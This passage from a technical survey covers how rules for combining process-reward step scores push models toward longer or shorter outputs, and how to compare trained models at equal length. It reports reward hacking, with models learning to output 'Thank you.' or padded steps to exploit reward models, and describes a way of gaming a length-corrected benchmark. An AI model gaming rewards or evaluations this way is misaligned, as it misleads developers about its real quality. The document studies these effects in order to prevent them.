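If a low score is −0.5 and every other score is 0.9, the expected minimum is 0.83 for one step, 0.34 for ten and −0.32 for forty. A model trained on the minimum can therefore raise its expected reward by writing fewer steps, even if the quality of the steps doesn't change.

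Some of this pressure is justified, because when low scores mark real mistakes, a 40-step solution is more likely to contain one, and a shorter route to the same answer is better. The rest comes from false alarms and noise. Suppose every step is correct and the PRM's scores are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1. The expected minimum is then 0.90 for one step, 0.82 for ten and 0.80 for forty. GRPO would enlarge these small differences whenever the answers in a group are otherwise equally good.

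Using the minimum also gives no credit for correcting a mistake. If a model makes an error in step 5 and fixes it in step 6, the solution gets the low score from step 5. The final answer may still be right, so a reward for correctness can preserve useful checking that the minimum would discourage.

Merging steps can also raise the minimum. A PRM has ten chances of a false alarm when it scores ten steps, but only one when the same text is written as a single step. A perfect PRM would still find any real mistake in the merged text, but one that detects mistakes less reliably in long steps would miss some.

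### "Thank you." as a complete answer

PURE's late failure with PRM scores alone is consistent with this pressure. The model learned to write short, irrelevant outputs such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues observed this failure in every experiment that used the PRM alone.

They attribute the problem to the PRM rather than the minimum. The PRM's input is only the text so far, so its score for "Thank you." can't reflect whether a solution will follow. The phrase gets a high score because it contains no mathematical error. They suggest that a PRM that writes out its judgement might avoid the problem, and report that correctness rewards on a tenth of the problems prevented it.

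The flaw in the PRM explains why useless text such as a polite phrase gets a high score, but the aggregation rule determines how much of it the model has a reason to write. Under a sum, the model would have a reason to repeat the phrase until it reaches the generation limit. With a minimum, a phrase that scores 0.9 earns at most 0.9 however many times it is repeated, and any further step risks lowering the reward, so the model writes the phrase only once. Like Clip, a minimum therefore needs a separate reward for finishing the task.

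### Rewards that depend on step markers

Step tags and blank lines share a weakness, because the model writes them and training can change how often they appear. Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *ExpRL*, used another marker, three hash signs in a row, because their model wrote it between reasoning steps by default. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematical problems that it had failed to solve in 64 attempts. A copy of the same model judged each attempt by comparing it with a human-written solution that the model in training never saw.

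In one version of the method, the judge scores the text up to each marker on a scale from 0 to 1. If $s_k$ is the score after segment $k$ and $s_T$ is the score of the complete output, the credit for a segment is

$$A_k = \begin{cases} s_1 - s_T & \text{if } k = 1,\\ s_k - s_{k-1} & \text{if } k > 1.\end{cases}$$

These credits sum to zero for any number of segments, so adding markers can't raise the total. The method subtracts the final score from the first segment's score so that the first credit is on the same scale as the later differences and doesn't dominate the update.

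As in Delta, however, individual tokens can still receive positive or negative credit when the total is fixed. Suppose the scores after three segments are 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00. The later segments get +0.25 and +0.50, and the first gets −0.75 because the solution improved after it. If the scores instead fall from 0.50 to 0.25 to 0, the first segment gets +0.50. The formula therefore discourages the openings of solutions that later improve and encourages the openings of solutions that later get worse.

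It could also discourage the model from writing the marker. If the marker that ends the first segment receives that segment's credit, each improving solution makes the marker less probable. An output with no markers has only one segment, whose credit is $s_1 - s_1 = 0$, so nothing would push the model to use markers again. This follows from the formula and is not a measured result, but a developer using such a reward should track the number of markers per output.

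Xiang and colleagues also give a reward of 0 to any output longer than 16,384 tokens, so that the model can't gain by writing excessively long text. In the other version of their method, which gives the whole output one score, this works as a penalty because zero is the lowest possible score and GRPO compares it with the rest of the group. With segment credits, there may be no penalty for exceeding the limit, because if the zero replaces every score in the output, the differences between scores are also zero.

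### Averages over an agent's steps

Developers of agents have a stronger reason to control for the number of steps, since an agent can keep clicking for as long as the episode allows. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, trained agents that operate ordinary computer programs by looking at screenshots. Their reward adds the average step score to a score for the whole episode:

$$R = S^{\text{episode}} + \frac{2}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} S_k^{\text{step}} .$$

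They chose an average over a sum so that an agent earns nothing extra by taking more steps.

A judge model puts each step into one of nine classes with fixed scores. Completing part of the task scores 0.15, correcting an earlier error scores 0.05, and a routine step in the right direction scores 0. A detour scores −0.05, and a wrong action that affects the result scores −0.15. Even if these scores were summed, an agent would gain little by adding unnecessary steps, because routine steps score 0 and the penalty for a detour cancels the reward for correcting it.

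The average also depends on length. Suppose an agent completes two parts of a task and all its other steps are routine. The step term is 0.12 if the episode has 5 steps and 0.04 if it has 15, so finishing sooner earns more reward. If the agent instead makes two serious errors, the step term is −0.12 over 5 steps and −0.04 over 15, so a failing agent can reduce its penalty by adding routine steps. A limit of 15 steps per training episode kept this effect small.

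With a 7-billion-parameter agent on tasks in a presentation program, adding the averaged step term to the episode score raised success on test tasks from 33.62 to 38.84 per cent. Wan and colleagues estimate from repeated runs that the success rate has a standard deviation of about 2 points. The difference between two runs would then have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so a gain of 5.2 points is promising but could be chance. The experiment also compared the average only with no step term, and testing whether averaging kept the episodes shorter would require a run with a sum.

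They also tried adding each step's own score to the episode's reward and subtracting a mean pooled over all steps in the group. A similar calculation collapsed solutions to one step in *ScalePRM*, but here each step's advantage contains only its own reward, so the algorithm subtracts the mean once from each advantage instead of accumulating it over later steps. Compared with the average, this version changed test success by between −10.0 and +10.3 points across six settings, with no consistent gain.

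Steps also differ in length, and *StepOPSD* (Zhang, Lin and Wu, 2026) is designed to stop long steps from dominating the update. An older copy of the agent rescores each token after seeing a successful attempt at the same task. The difference between the two probabilities makes the token's advantage larger or smaller without changing its sign. The method then rescales these adjustments so that their average size per token is the same in every step.

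Steps with the same average adjustment per token still have different totals if their lengths differ. If the average is 0.02, a step of 20 tokens has a total adjustment of 0.4 and a step of 200 tokens has 4. The longer step still has ten times the influence, but now only in proportion to its length. Giving every step the same total would require dividing by the number of tokens, as *PAMT* does with its step rewards.

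In one comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the agent's average number of actions on simulated household tasks fell from 29.2 to 24.3 when they put a tighter limit on each adjustment. Both runs used the same rule for equalising steps, so that rule can't explain the difference.

### Averages in preference training

Researchers working on human preferences met the same choice between sums and averages earlier. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. It scores each answer with a sum of log-ratios,

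$$\beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

and widens the gap between the two scores. With $\beta = 1$, a 400-token answer with an average log-ratio of 0.01 scores 4, and a 100-token answer with 0.03 scores 3. A longer answer can thus score higher on the strength of many tiny changes.

SimPO (2024) drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token. SamPO (2024) keeps the log-ratios but randomly draws the same number of tokens from each answer. In the example, it would use 100 tokens from each, giving expected scores of 1 and 3.

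An average log-probability favours predictable text. If 100 tokens average −0.8 and the next 100 are near-certain repetitions that average −0.1, the overall average rises to −0.45. This risk is limited in preference training because the answers come from a fixed dataset, so the model can't pad them to raise its score. Using the same average as a reward for the model's own outputs would directly reward repetition.

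### The pressure each rule leaves

The table compares the rules at equal quality. "Calculation" means that the pressure follows from the formula, but no experiment described here has isolated it.

| Rule | Remaining pressure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of step scores | More steps if extra steps score above zero on average, fewer if below | Gao and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues |
| Sum after Clip | Fewer steps, more strongly at a high threshold | Calculation |
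| Sum after Delta | A small, bounded incentive to continue | Calculation |
| Average step score | More easy steps in flawed solutions, fewer hard steps | Rahman and colleagues |
| Scores divided by step count, minus a pooled mean, then summed | Fewer steps if most are correct, more if most are wrong | Rahman and colleagues for the collapse; calculation for the reversal |
| Lowest score, with a baseline subtracted at every step | Fewer but longer steps if the baseline is positive | Cheng and colleagues |
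| Exact lowest score | Fewer steps | Calculation; consistent with the short outputs in PURE |
| Weighted approximation of the lowest score | Mostly fewer steps, but much high-scoring filler can raise the value | Calculation |
| Score differences, with the final score subtracted from the first segment | Fewer step markers in solutions that improve | Calculation |
| Episode score plus average step score | Shorter successful episodes, longer failed ones | Calculation |
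| Average log-probability per token | More predictable text, if the model writes the answers | Calculation |
| One verdict on the whole output | None from adding scores, but added text can mislead the judge | Rahman and colleagues |

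## Comparing trained models at equal length

Every rule for combining step scores puts some pressure on length, so models trained with different rewards usually write outputs of different lengths, which makes the models hard to compare. The usual measure for chat assistants is the *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's, but both people and language models tend to prefer longer answers. The training reward is no better a measure, because it may also favour length and training has already pushed it up.

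### How much judges favour length

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat service whose users sometimes choose between two responses without knowing which models wrote them. A response 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20 per cent of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67 per cent. Some of the longer responses were presumably better, but *Style Over Substance* (2025), a study of human and model judges, reports that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short.

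The effect is easier to isolate when a model is the judge. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, uses a version of GPT-4 to compare each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared the baseline model with its own standard answers. Its win rate was 64.3 per cent when they asked it for as much detail as possible and 22.9 per cent when they asked it to be concise. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so a similar rise in win rate after training would be weak evidence that a new reward had improved the model.

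Reward models can also score longer answers higher. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained three reward models on different preference datasets and used them to score eight answers to each prompt. The average correlation between reward and length was between 0.55 and 0.72. The reward models picked the preferred answer in 61.5 to 80 per cent of held-out comparisons, while always picking the longer answer was right for 56 to 63 per cent of the pairs in the datasets.

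### Comparing within length bands

The simplest control sorts outputs into bands by length and compares the two models within each band. Suppose each model writes 100 outputs.

| Length | Old model: outputs | Average reward | New model: outputs | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 tokens | 80 | 0.40 | 20 | 0.45 |
| 200 tokens or more | 20 | 0.70 | 80 | 0.75 |
| All | 100 | 0.46 | 100 | 0.69 |

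The average reward rises by 0.23, but within each band it rises by only 0.05. About 22 per cent of the gain remains at equal length, and the rest comes from the new model producing more of its outputs in the higher-scoring band. If the new model had scored 0.05 lower than the old one in both bands, the overall average would still have risen from 0.46 to 0.59.

When the gain differs between length bands, the developer needs to average it across them. Singhal and colleagues used bands of 20 tokens and weighted each band by the number of outputs it contained from both models. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO and one reward per answer.

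| Training data | Average length before and after (tokens) | Rise in reward | Share left at equal length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 2.0 |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 53.4 |
| RLCD (dialogue) | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 27.2 |

The Stack model was already close to the generation limit before training, so it had less to gain from length.

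Comparing outputs within length bands only works where the two models' lengths overlap. On WebGPT and Stack, few outputs from before and after training were equally long, so the 2.0 per cent depends on a small part of the data. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the runs with a KL penalty three times as strong. The WebGPT model's outputs then averaged only 120 tokens. Its reward rose much less, and 15.1 per cent of that rise remained at equal length. Length still accounted for most of the gain, but the exact share is uncertain.

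The two models' answers in a length band can also come from different prompts. The old model's long answers may come mostly from the hardest questions, while the new model gives long answers to every question. Sampling many answers to each prompt and comparing those of similar length within the prompt would remove this difference.

Singhal and colleagues also trained a control that a developer could copy. It received no learned reward at all, only

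$$1 - \left|\frac{T}{L} - 1\right|,$$

which is highest when the output has a target length of $L$ tokens. Against the model before training, this control won 56 per cent of comparisons on WebGPT, 59 on Stack and 64 on RLCD. The learned rewards reached 58, 58 and 63. If a run with dense rewards can't beat a run trained only to write outputs of the same length, the step scores have probably added little.

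The control did more than lengthen answers, however. Its outputs on WebGPT averaged 118 tokens, while choosing the longest of eight answers from the untrained model gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48 per cent of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the control from padding its answers with repetitive text and pushed it towards more descriptive ones. Without the penalty, the control's win rate on WebGPT fell to 53 per cent.

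### Length as a term in a regression

A regression uses all the comparisons at once instead of dividing them into bands. Dubois and colleagues model the probability that the judge prefers model $m$ to baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ as

$$\mathrm{logistic}\left[(\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right],$$

where the logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50 per cent.

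The first term is the difference in general strength between the two models. In the second, $\ell_m - \ell_b$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length influences the judge. Because $\tanh$ levels off, the first standard deviation of extra length adds 0.76 to its value and the second adds only 0.20. The third term allows for instructions on which the baseline is unusually strong or weak. In it, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ is how much that difficulty affects this pair of models.

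The length-controlled win rate is the fitted regression's average predicted probability over all instructions, with the length term set to zero. Suppose the strength difference is −0.4, $\phi$ is 0.8 and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, which makes the length term 0.61. Without the instruction term, the probability that the judge prefers the model is $\mathrm{logistic}(-0.4 + 0.61)$, or 55 per cent. At equal length, it is $\mathrm{logistic}(-0.4)$, or 40 per cent.

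After the correction, a 2023 version of GPT-4 that gave short answers rose from 15.8 to 30.2 per cent and gained 20 places on the leaderboard. The largest falls were among open models trained on preferences, which is consistent with the suspicion that their developers had, knowingly or not, optimised for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

Dubois and colleagues checked whether the new scores were better by comparing them with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for this improvement is suggestive (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect standard, since its voters like long answers too.

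Prompting for brevity or detail still moves the corrected score, but by less. These are win rates in per cent:

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Standard: raw | Standard: corrected | Detailed: raw | Detailed: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 preview (the baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
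| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |

Across all the models tested, the typical variation between the three prompts fell from about 25 to 10 per cent of the score. Some of the remaining variation may reflect real differences in quality, because a model told to be brief can leave out something useful.

The correction can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues took answers from GPT-4, kept those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut the rest to a few characters. The raw win rate was 3.7 per cent. Every shortened answer loses, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would do well at equal length. This gave a corrected win rate of 25.9 per cent. With a penalty on large values of $\phi$, the regression attributes losses to the model being weak before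 it attributes them to length, which lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2 per cent.

This pattern can appear without anyone cheating. Several of the rewards in earlier sections make a model stop early, and it may do so mostly on prompts that are hard for it. Its failures would then be short and its successes of normal length, so the corrected win rate could overstate the model's quality. A developer should therefore also check the raw win rate.

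Length bands are even easier to exploit. Dubois and colleagues tried averaging a model's win rates in two bands, one for answers longer than the baseline's and one for shorter answers. The same trick raised the score by 40.8 points, because a few good answers could fill one of the bands. The regression has a related weakness. If a model's answers are nearly always twice as long as the baseline's, the prediction at equal length is an extrapolation, and the result doesn't show this.

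### Style control on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena introduced a similar correction in August 2024. The leaderboard uses a *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each model a strength and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to it: length in tokens, and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. They measure length relative to the size of the answers,

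$$\frac{T_A - T_B}{T_A + T_B},$$

so 520 tokens against 500 counts as a difference of 0.02, and 40 against 20 as 0.33. Length had the largest effect of the four. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

The method has since become routine. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, found the effects of style fairly stable over time. However, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the web search ranking returned to the uncorrected version by default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026, Arena used the same technique to correct for two other biases in votes from a new source: a preference for the answer on the left and an advantage for models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns.

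Scale AI corrects its ranking for length, formatting and loading time. In September 2025, correcting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth, while GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

In comparisons of models trained on step scores, correcting for formatting may be as necessary as correcting for length. The padded outputs in Gao et al. and Cheng et al. were full of steps that read like headings, and *From Lists to Emojis* reports that preference models also favour lists, bold text and emojis.

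Even a perfectly corrected win rate would measure the judge's preferences. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, 2025) found that model judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. When an answer can be right or wrong, checking whether it is correct gives better evidence than a win rate.

### Accuracy at several token budgets

On mathematics or programming tasks an automatic checker can replace the judge, and padding doesn't turn a wrong answer into a right one. Length still matters, because a model may reach a higher accuracy only by writing more, and the old model might have done as well with the same number of tokens. The comparison therefore needs accuracy at several fixed budgets. If output $i$ has $T_i$ tokens, accuracy at a budget of $B$ tokens is

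$$A(B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,\text{output } i \text{ is correct and } T_i \le B\,\right].$$

An output that is unfinished at $B$ tokens counts as wrong. Excluding such outputs would inflate the measured accuracy of a model that often fails to finish. Suppose 40 of 100 outputs hit the limit and 54 of the other 60 are correct. Accuracy is 54 per cent when the unfinished outputs are counted as wrong, but would be 90 per cent if they were excluded.

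If the model doesn't know its budget, one set of outputs sampled at the largest budget is enough to compute the whole curve, because the first $B$ tokens of each output would have been the same under a limit of $B$. The made-up figures below compare a model trained on correctness alone with one that also received step scores.

| Budget (tokens) | Correctness only (%) | With step scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
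| 1,000 | 42 | 25 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 44 |
| 4,000 | 52 | 55 |
| 8,000 | 52 | 58 |

A single test at 8,000 tokens would show the second model ahead by 6 points. The full table shows that it is better only when it can write long outputs, and much worse when it can't. But the first model's accuracy doesn't improve beyond 4,000 tokens, so the second has learned to use a larger budget in a way the first can't. If the second model were more accurate at every budget, the developer would not have to weigh accuracy against length.

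The strict rule can be too harsh on a model that has found the answer but hasn't stopped. Student models with a mismatched end token often gave the correct answer early and then repeated it. To separate failing to find the answer from failing to stop, the developer can plot a second curve by ending the reasoning at each budget and asking for a final answer, as Yue and colleagues did to measure progress. A large gap between the two curves means the model has trouble finishing.

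Most of the dense-reward experiments in earlier sections report accuracy at one generation limit and, at best, average length. Those two figures are sometimes enough to compare models. For example, the step rewards of Yue and colleagues cut average length on AIME 2024 by almost half without lowering accuracy, so that result needs no correction for length. But when accuracy and length both rise, the averages can't show whether the same gain was possible at the old length.

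Wan and colleagues instead measured length at equal accuracy, for reinforcement learning with and without token-level distillation. They chose the problems that the model solved reliably at one checkpoint and kept that set fixed. Choosing again at every checkpoint would have added newly solved, harder problems and raised the average length even if the answers to the old problems had not changed.

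Their measurements show that two models can gain equally in accuracy and still differ in answer length. They trained one model on problems of every difficulty and another only on hard ones, both with outcome rewards and a limit of 4,096 tokens. After 400 steps, both had gained 11.8 percentage points in accuracy. On problems that the first model had solved reliably by step 100, its answers were 43 per cent longer than the shortest reference length, and those of the model trained on hard problems were 55 per cent longer. Repeated phrases and words of hesitation also became more common. The set contained only 26 problems, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other tests.

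### When length is how the model improved

The main objection to all these controls is that longer answers can be better. A model that learns to check its work will write more and make fewer mistakes. Holding length fixed may hide this gain by removing the benefit of the checking along with the padding. Singhal and colleagues accept that it may be legitimate to optimise for length, since longer answers can be more informative.

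Whether a comparison should remove the effect of length depends on whether length is a confounder or a mediator. A *confounder* influences both the supposed cause and the result. If one model answered harder questions than the other, difficulty would be a confounder, and a fair comparison would have to remove its effect. A *mediator* is influenced by the cause and in turn influences the result. If a new reward makes answers longer and the longer answers win more often, length is a mediator, and its effect on the win rate is part of the reward's effect.

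Researchers have treated length as both a confounder and a mediator. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) treat it as a confounder in *Loose lips sink ships*, but they study how a reward model learns from existing preference data, where annotators' liking for long answers gets mixed up with their judgement of quality. Dubois and colleagues treat it as an unwanted mediator. The mediator view is right for two training runs tested on the same prompts. The developer chose the reward first and the lengths followed from it, so length can't have influenced the choice of reward.

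The raw win rate then estimates the *total effect* of the new reward, and the length-controlled win rate estimates its *direct effect*, the part that doesn't pass through length. In the worked example for the regression, these were 55 and 40 per cent. Neither is the model's true quality, because the raw rate includes the judge's preference for long answers and the length-controlled rate leaves out anything useful in the extra text. Reporting both at least shows how much of the result depends on length.

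To measure how much the extra text helps, a developer has to change the length directly. Suppose training raises accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent and average length from 500 to 900 tokens. If the old model also reaches 70 per cent when a prompt makes it write 900 tokens, training has mainly taught the model to write more, which the prompt could have done without the extra training. If the old model stays at 60 per cent, the new one uses its tokens better, and a comparison at 500 tokens alone could have missed this. The developer can also condense the new model's answers and see whether a fact-checking judge still prefers them.

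Such experiments also address a weakness of the regressions. Even on identical prompts, something else can make an answer both longer and better. Li and colleagues give the example of a written-out chain of reasoning. A regression will attribute the better result to the answer's length, although the reasoning was responsible. They describe their analysis as observational and propose randomised trials as the next step.

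One of Scale AI's corrections, for loading time, illustrates the problem. Users preferred slower responses, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. Correcting for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. But that version is slow because it reasons before it answers, so if the reasoning improved some of its answers, the correction also removed credit for that improvement.

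### Reward models that learned to prefer short answers

The corrections can also overshoot when developers build them into the reward model. *One Bias After Another*, published in March 2026, tested five reward models on its short and padded answers to mathematical questions, counting how often each model scored a correct answer above a wrong one. The short correct answers were about as long as the wrong ones. If length didn't affect the scores, a model would score the correct answer higher equally often with the short and padded versions.

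None of the five models passed. The oldest, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but it usually picked the correct answer when that answer was padded, so a test that used only long correct answers would have overstated its accuracy. Several newer models picked the correct answer less often when it was padded. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and the paper suggests that this selection can introduce a preference for short ones.

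Singhal and colleagues saw a milder version of this in 2023. They removed comparisons from the training data until the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length went from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, which is close to chance. On Stack, accuracy also fell, from 70 to 61.9 per cent, but a model trained with the corrected reward won 57 per cent of comparisons against one trained with the original, with outputs of 148 tokens instead of 257.

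*One Bias After Another* proposes a repair that works in both directions. It averages the reward model's internal activations over padded correct answers and over short ones, and takes the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length. Removing that component from the activations before the model computes a reward,

$$h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p,$$

where $h$ is the activation vector and $p$ is the length direction scaled to length 1, made the gap between short and padded answers much smaller without lowering accuracy on the short ones. The paper tested this on finished answers, so whether it would work on the scores of single steps is an open question.

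Overcorrection for length affects evaluation as well as training. If a developer uses one of the newer reward models as the judge, a model whose outputs became shorter during training gets an unfair advantage. Correcting the win rate by regression helps only if the estimated effect of length can be negative. The judge therefore needs the same padding test as the reward.
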